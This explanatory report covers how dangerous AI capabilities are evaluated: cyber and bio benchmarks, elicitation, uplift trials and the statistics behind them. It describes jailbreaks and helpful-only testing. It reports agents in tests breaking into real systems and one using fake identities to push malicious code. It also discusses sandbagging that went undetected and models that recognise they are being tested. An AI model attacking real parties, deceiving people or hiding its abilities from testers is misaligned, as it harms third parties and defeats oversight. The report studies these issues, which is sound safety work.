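Biology has fewer tasks of this sort, because a computer cannot check most laboratory work. Researchers can still test whether an agent can use biologists' software. SecureBio asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and a version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance on six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also studied this ability in October 2026. If agents can rebuild these models, restricting access to the originals gives less protection.

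Agentic tests still simplify the threat. Many of them tell the model where the flaw is, and success on a single machine is weak evidence that a model could carry out an attack across a whole network. Some testers use *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where the agent must chain many steps. The security company Irregular has a set of ten long attack scenarios, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on them rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with Astra.

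### Experts

In red-teaming, specialists question or direct the model themselves to see whether it gives dangerous help. They can press it on a vague answer or recognise that a plausible plan would fail. They usually have no answer key, so the result is a judgement that is hard for others to repeat or compare across models.

Expert review can cast doubt on a high score. On a SecureBio test about evading biosecurity screening, a version of Astra gave the first answer that SecureBio had seen earn full marks. According to OpenAI, SecureBio's expert reviewers then raised possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, and did not determine whether it would work in practice.

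Experts can also have a model work on a real target while they watch, mainly to keep the exercise safe and check that any success is genuine. This is the closest testers can get to the cyber threat model without attacking anyone, but it takes skilled people days to produce a handful of results.

### Elicitation

A model's test score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the capability. This process, called elicitation, is meant to produce the result that a skilled and patient attacker would get.

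Refusals are the most obvious obstacle, because a model that scores badly on questions about pathogens may either not know the answers or have declined to give them. Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly (63.3%) and refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct, which raises the score to 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio excludes refused questions when scoring its own tests, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. The warning mark is 80%, so Astra is below it on the raw score and above it with either correction. OpenAI's method deliberately gives an upper limit, because a model may refuse questions that it would have got wrong.

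Developers can test a version of the model that they have trained not to refuse, often called a *helpful-only* model, which they do not release to the public. If they tested only the version that refuses, they would not know how much harm the model could do without its refusals. This matters because a user may find a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round the refusals, and someone who steals the model can train them away.

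Testing a helpful-only version can still underestimate a model's ability. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher figure. Testers also switch off the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges, as SecureBio did for its capability tests.

Another obstacle is that most tests limit how much computation an agent may use, while a determined attacker can use more. AISI reported in 2026 that raising these limits changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

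Testers also let the model try more than once. On SRE-Bench, where models work out what a program does without seeing its source code, noze gives GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate as 55.9% on one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the model had the same 55.9% chance of success on every task and every attempt, its success rate within four attempts would have been about 96% (1 − 0.441⁴). Most of the failures must therefore have come from tasks that the model could rarely or never do.

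A model's success over repeated attempts matters more when an attacker can tell which attempt worked. An attacker can quickly see whether an exploit runs, so they can make a hundred attempts and keep one that works. Someone following laboratory advice has no such quick check, so the model's typical answer matters more than its best one.

OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. If the model were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, the results would understate its abilities even further.

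### How OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability

To reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, a model must be able to attack well-defended systems largely on its own, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many of them. OpenAI's evidence about Astra came in three main steps.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and must write an exploit. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried, while noze lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5%. This showed that Astra could exploit flaws that someone else had found. The test didn't measure whether Astra could find new ones, and Astra might have read about the 41 flaws during training. In one task, OpenAI found that Astra failed to exploit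 the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI then built an internal benchmark from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the cutoff for Astra's training data. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. Astra's fall from 100% on the original benchmark doesn't measure how much it had memorised, because the newer flaws may be harder and OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of full success, while the original benchmark also rewards partial progress. The comparison between the models is more informative, since Astra did more than three times as well as its predecessor on flaws that neither is likely to have seen. During the test, Astra also discovered two unreported flaws and used them in its exploits, which was closer to the Critical definition than anything the benchmark was meant to measure.

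The last step was to give Astra real targets and no hints. OpenAI's security experts set it to work on a widely used, hardened browser and on the core of a hardened operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. In both cases Astra found the flaws itself.

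Unlike the benchmarks, these assessments provided evidence of how the model performs against unknown flaws in real, defended software when nobody guides it. But OpenAI describes only two targets, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI doesn't name the two products because some users may not have installed the fixes.

Irregular's outside tests partly fill the gap. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These failures are hard to reconcile with the result from OpenAI's own experts, though the targets differed and Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet, which may explain some of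 the discrepancy. Together, the results are good evidence that Astra can sometimes find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without help. Concluding that it can do so across many systems is more of an extrapolation, though a cautious one for a developer to make.

### When to test, and how much margin to leave

Developers can start testing a model during training. OpenAI based its first warning about Astra, in August, on tests and expert assessments of the unfinished model. Early testing gives a company time to prepare, but the results can be misleading. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning, the later training that teaches it to carry out tasks.

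Another round of testing is useful before a company's own staff start using the model, because an agent that is good at hacking could do damage inside the company. OpenAI did not let staff use Astra widely until the model had passed new tests of how reliably it behaves as intended and gone through a period of restricted use.

Testing is usually most extensive just before release, when outside evaluators take part and time is short. AISI examined whether Astra could hide its reasoning from monitoring systems, but could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. Developers also need to retest a released model periodically, because users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to better tools.

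A safety buffer is meant to cover what happens between tests, so its size should depend on how fast capabilities grow. The best-known measure of that growth is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months, which is about 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

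Suppose that a developer decided a model with a 40-hour horizon needed stronger safeguards. Real thresholds are not worded this way, but the arithmetic would be similar. To avoid passing 40 hours before the next test, the developer would have to act when the measured horizon reached:

- about 22 hours with a test every three months (40 ÷ 1.8);
- about 13 hours with a test every six months (40 ÷ 3.2).

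This allows for growth but not for error in the test. Even after METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the upper end of its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central figure. A developer that tests quarterly and wants to allow for an error of that size as well would have to act when the estimate reaches about 10 hours. Such a wide buffer would lead to restrictions on many models that are well short of the threshold.

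The buffer also has to keep up with the trend. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, so it grew about 1.8-fold in half a year. It now grows that much in three months, so a developer who used to test twice a year would need to test four times a year to keep the same margin. This schedule assumes smooth growth, but a single new model can jump well ahead of the trend.

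Time horizon is only a proxy for danger. A model could manage 20-hour programming jobs and know little virology, and task length doesn't distinguish a repair from an attack. The measure also relies partly on estimates. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what models manage in real work. By Naam's calculation, horizons extrapolated from METR's data at an 80% success rate are 33 times those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because most ordinary work is messier than a benchmark. The gap is less reassuring for hacking, where an attacker can choose tidy, checkable tasks that suit the model. AISI tracks cyber tasks separately and has also found that the length models can complete doubles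 every few months, at an accelerating rate.

### When the test itself does harm

Good elicitation means removing a capable model's safeguards and giving it tools and a hard problem. Tests run this way went wrong more than once in July 2026.

Agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, which suggests the agents were running without them. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems. For Astra's tests, it used an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline. It built the planted-target test, on which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differed sharply, from the hardest ExploitGym tasks.

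AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

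In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) covered the incident together with two that OpenAI disclosed on the same day. "Escaped" is misleading for the British case, because AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as an attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents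 also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulated environment to test whether the model's attacks could be excused by a belief that everyone it met was part of the simulation. Mythos 5 did often reason that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models and advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a test. In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own test, however,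 Astra never went after the planted targets.

Anthropic also disclosed three incidents on 30 July and blamed a misconfigured test environment that another organisation ran. According to the American radio station WDEZ, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it made three changes. It tightened control of internet access, which testers must now justify each time, and introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. It also reviewed the design of its tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. With tighter control, some scores may understate what a model could do for a real attacker, because an agent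 without internet access lacks tools that the attacker would have.

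## How much does a model add to what people can already do?

A model with a high test score may still provide no uplift, because a person might have found the same answers with a search engine.

People also often get less out of a model than it could give them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using language models scored 25% on a set of molecular biology questions, while a model working alone scored 49%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026), but it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

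### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers can measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. They recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat model and randomly assign them to work with or without the AI model. If participants chose for themselves, the more skilled or motivated ones might favour the model, and a difference between the groups could reflect the people instead of the technology. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it, so their expectations about AI cannot affect the marks. The researchers then compare the groups and estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

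How much a model adds in a study depends on who takes part, what they do and what they would otherwise use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the loose term "human uplift study" with a description that states all of these. Someone with no training in biology may be unable to act on good advice, while an expert may not need it. The result also depends on how long people have. A model that summarises sources quickly is a large advantage over two days, but people with only a search engine may catch up over two months.

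Anthropic argues that the comparison group should use the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. Researchers usually block AI tools for this group, so the trial measures what AI adds compared with having no AI at all. If the group could use last year's models, the trial would measure what the new model adds to those, which is closer to marginal risk and usually smaller.

The reading material given to participants can also change the result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, both groups of novices received a published paper that described the key method. Those with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model would have helped most with finding the method, which the paper had already given to both groups. This explanation is plausible, but the result is weak evidence because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the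 instructions.

### What a small trial can show

Suppose 150 novices attempt a difficult task, 75 with the model and 75 without it. Six succeed with the model (8%) and three succeed without it (4%). The success rate is twice as high with the model, but with only nine successes in total, a few lucky or unlucky people could change that ratio a great deal.

A 95% confidence interval shows how much. Statisticians calculate it for a ratio by working with logarithms. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and its standard error, a measure of the variation due to chance, is

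√(1/6 − 1/75 + 1/3 − 1/75) ≈ 0.69.

The interval for the logarithm is 0.69 ± 1.96 × 0.69, or about −0.66 to 2.04. Converting back gives a ratio between about 0.5 and 7.7. The results are compatible with a model that halves the chance of success and with one that raises it more than sevenfold.

This trial cannot establish a doubling, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. A trial this small could not rule out a doubling either. If three people had succeeded in each group, the observed ratio would be 1, but the interval would still run from about 0.2 to 4.8. A finding of "no statistically significant difference" would therefore reflect the trial's imprecision as much as the model's effect.

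These studies are limited mainly by how few participants succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 4% to 8%, researchers would need roughly 550 people in each group. They could instead set an easier task or give credit for partial progress, but the result would then be weaker evidence about whether anyone could complete an attack.

### Trials of written planning

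Most early trials tested written planning because it is cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without language models from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large as the one RAND observed about 64% of the time. An OpenAI study from the same year gave GPT-4 to half of 100 biology experts and students and found small, statistically insignificant improvements. Both studies tested models that are now very old.

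Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial with human participants by July 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published that May, describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports these results:

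| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 under the same rubric. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger protections, which it switched on that month.

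That caution was sensible, because small changes in the internet group's average shift the ratio noticeably. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been about 2.9. The upper mark was also badly matched to the scale, since even perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's average. Anthropic did have an alternative mark based on raw uplift. The ratio also compares scores, not chances of success. Every participant's plan, including those that scored well, contained at least one critical failure.

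Anthropic did not repeat this trial for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that the company already gives its best models the stronger protections, so it now reserves expensive trials for models below the frontier, to find out whether they need them too.

In April 2026, however, the system card for Mythos Preview included two new trials. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's evaluations, describes one in which participants wrote virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5, 6.6 for those using the newer Opus 4.6, and 11.6 for those with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The models clearly helped, but people using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using its predecessor, which suggests that differences of about one error may be due to chance. In the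 other trial, which used catastrophic scenarios, the graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Amazon ran a much larger planning trial, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. The 527 participants were non-experts, spread across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group worked with only the internet, another worked with an unreleased frontier model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

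Only the radiological scenario met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift. In chemistry, the graders rated 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level or better, but the plans did not improve enough to meet the standard, so good advice evidently does not always produce uplift. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra time.

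Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect. Their novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making them roughly three and a half times as accurate. The paper gives the increase as 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

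This evidence is narrower than the interval suggests. Ten people, none with a science background, answered the written questions, alternating between using a model and working without one in a fixed order. Another 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants already had experience prompting language models. The study is convincing evidence that models help people answer hard biology questions, but weaker evidence of how much models would help a typical novice.

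### A trial in the laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025, working on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no technical instructions.

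Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end of the study. All ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so a doubling remains possible, as in the example of 75 people per group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, a difference their sample was large enough to detect. At the low rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

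Other measures favoured the models. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The most reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest advantage, possibly none, and probably not a very large one.

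### Why do written and laboratory results differ?

Part of the difference comes from scoring. Every plan in Anthropic's trial contained critical failures, but graders gave partial credit. Every group would have scored zero if only flawless plans had counted. Active Site's main measure did require complete success, but its measures of partial progress tended to favour participants with access to models, as the written trials had. The two kinds of trial therefore conflict less than their headline numbers do.

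The popular explanation for the remaining gap is that novices lack tacit knowledge, or practical know-how. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices couldn't recognise wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph to one. But participants who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped much.

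A later analysis of the transcripts, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the poor results to the models. It examined a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the physical work. The participants' notebooks show that only 29 people with models used the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded at the physical stage. The original trial data had seemed to show that 56 chose the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made the failures look like a lack of hands-on skill. Many of those 56 had actually failed at the computer step, which required no laboratory skill, and the models had often given wrong advice.

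The 41% figure does not show what would have happened if everyone had received good advice, because the 29 may have been more able than the rest. The finding still matters for forecasts because developers can correct a model's mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The newer models also respond better to poorly written questions.

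Some biosecurity researchers think safety assessments rely far too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One success in chemistry is limited evidence about biology, and we don't know from it how many others tried and failed. Active Site's own data partly support the sceptics, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which its researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But few people in either group finished the core tasks, even though Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory,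 which a real attacker would have to set up.

Automation could make the dispute less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. Users of such a system need less practical skill, but people still built and stocked AutoDNA and fixed some of its faults. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it.

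Models are also now much more capable than those in the laboratory trial. In May 2025, expert testing suggested that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to give experts substantial help with new biological threats. By June 2026, Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both are judgements rather than trial results, but the change is large enough that Active Site's finding should not reassure anyone about today's models.

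### Can trials keep up with releases?

Participants in Active Site's study started in June 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. A developer with a finished model will rarely wait eight months to decide whether to release it, and will probably have a better model by the time the results arrive.

Planning trials are faster because nobody carries out the plans. Amazon completed its trial before release, then changed the model's training and content filters because of the radiological result. When it tested the model again, the uplift no longer exceeded its thresholds. So a trial with hundreds of people can inform a release decision, at least when a company is willing to pay for it and the task is a written one. But experts have to guess whether the plans would work.

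Slow trials can still be useful if developers treat positive and negative results differently. A finding that a model gives substantial uplift usually still applies to its successors, which tend to be more capable, but a finding of little uplift becomes less informative with each new release. Anthropic's practice of running expensive trials on weaker models is consistent with this, because a negative result can justify lighter protections for the model tested without implying anything about stronger ones.

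Researchers could also give a new model the questions that novices asked in a 2025 trial and check within days whether its advice has improved. This would not show how novices would respond to the better advice, but it would indicate when another laboratory trial is worth running.

Expert forecasts are a poor substitute for trials. Specialists and skilled forecasters expected 12% of Active Site's internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, overestimating both the success rates and the effect of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. The respondents also thought that a future trial showing fivefold uplift would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused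 outbreak, presumably because laboratory skill is just one of the things an attacker needs.

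## Why is it hard to show that a dangerous capability is absent?

One working exploit is enough to show that a model can write exploits. A model that fails twenty times may lack the ability, but the testers may also have prompted it badly, given it too little time or chosen the wrong tasks, or the failures may have been bad luck. A developer has to rule out these other explanations before it can conclude that the capability is absent.

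### How much do twenty failures prove?

Bad luck is the easiest explanation to quantify. If a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a run of failures that long would have less than a 5% chance of happening. For 20 failures,

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

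If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Testers need about 300 failures with no successes to lower that limit to 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures.

A 1% success rate can still be dangerous, because someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

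| Failures in testing, with no success | Highest plausible success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,800 | 0.05% | 5% |

Automated tests can reach these numbers, but nobody is going to run 300 laboratory trials or 300 multi-day attacks on a browser.

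Real attempts are also rarely independent. If the model lacks a tool it needs, every attempt fails for the same reason, and 300 failures provide little more evidence than one. Three hundred failures on one task are also weak evidence about a slightly different task. Dependence can hinder an attacker too, since repeating the same mistake gains them little. The table therefore covers only the uncertainty from chance, and the other explanations for failure are usually harder to rule out.

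### Tests that are too weak, too familiar or too easy

Weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. In one test OpenAI used for the Critical level in biology, a model had to work out which of several similar proteins would bind to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and the newer Astra scored zero, even in a version trained not to refuse. Astra roughly matched or beat its predecessor on OpenAI's newer protein tests, so the zero may reflect how it approached this task more than what it knew. The test could also overstate ability, because some unfinished versions of Astra inferred from the name of a software setting that exactly one protein was correct. OpenAI has retired the test.

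Testers can guard against weak elicitation by showing how the score changes as they give the model more time and computation. If the score is still rising at the largest amounts they tried, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

*Contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data, usually inflates scores, so a model that fails despite having seen the answers is probably weak. But when a model scores well, testers who suspect contamination may dismiss a real ability as memory. Astra's perfect score on known browser flaws raised this suspicion, so OpenAI tested the model on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. In biology, developers use unpublished laboratory results. For example, OpenAI tests whether models can predict the effects of mutations in a human protein, using unpublished measurements of 411 mutations. However, outsiders cannot check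 the quality of such tests because they cannot see the questions.

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic had this problem in February 2026 when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have concluded that it fell short of an entry-level researcher only if it had scored below 0.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, reports that the company no longer runs these automated tests because recent models have passed the best human results on many of them. OpenAI has also retired the two tests it used for its High cyber level.

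Saturation can also give a developer a reason to set aside a worrying result. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and its score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Both reasons are fair, but a test can never reveal a capability if the developer treats low scores as reassuring and high scores as inconclusive. Developers can avoid this by building a harder test before the old one saturates, but they often lack the time.

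### Models that know they are being tested

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra shortly before its release. OpenAI reports that in 41.1% of samples, Astra's written reasoning included a reference to being evaluated. The figure was 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and 50.6% for Astra at its highest setting. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, partly because Apollo had only three days to test it.

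If a model recognises that it is being tested, this affects evidence about its behaviour more than evidence about its ability. The model may behave better than usual, but it cannot write an exploit that is beyond its ability, so a success is still evidence that it has the capability. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model could be deliberately underperforming.

One remedy is to exclude cases where a model mentions a test and see whether the result changes. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the next step in more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol, but it also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Stated recognition of a test therefore does not explain the improvement.

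This remedy misses models that recognise a test without writing that they do. Anthropic uses a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text, and applied it to an early version of Mythos 5.1 during a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. The tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that test recognition could considerably undermine safety assessments, and would do so even more if a model were dangerously misaligned. That seems right, because such a model would have the most reason to behave differently in a test.

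The most troubling possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI instructed it to, so testers cannot assume a low score is genuine just because their monitoring found nothing suspicious. The finding is not evidence that Astra is inclined to sandbag without instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions.

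Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 800 transcripts from its biology and cyber tests of Mythos 5.1. An AI grader scored every transcript 1 out of 10 or lower for signs of sandbagging. By the rule of thumb above, finding no cases in 800 would put the rate below about 0.4%, provided that the grader detects sandbagging when it occurs. OpenAI's finding concerns a different model, but it is a good reason to doubt that the grader does.

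Testers can reduce the problem by using evidence that is harder for a model to manipulate. They can look for scores that fall unexpectedly below those of earlier models, or for abilities that appear in everyday work but not in tests. A sandbagging model would have to hide an ability from its users as well as its testers, even though users have good reason to ask for its best work.

### A survey of sixteen employees

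In February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Its automated tests were largely saturated, so it relied mainly on the judgment of its own staff. It asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic reported that none thought this was more likely than not. They said the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

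The argument for this approach is sensible. People who work with a model every day see weaknesses that a benchmark misses, and a model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher is unlikely to replace a whole research department. Anthropic also admitted that it was becoming harder to demonstrate the model's limits with concrete tests.

In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to support it. The most serious problem was the wording of the answers staff could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40%, which would not be a very low risk, would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

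METR also thought that Anthropic's procedure might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no.

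Fifteen answers is a small sample, even taken at face value. If Anthropic had picked the 15 at random, up to 18% of its technical staff could still have held the opposite view. Based on its own trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work. The 16 employees estimated that the model raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. They do different jobs, but a range that wide suggests some were guessing.

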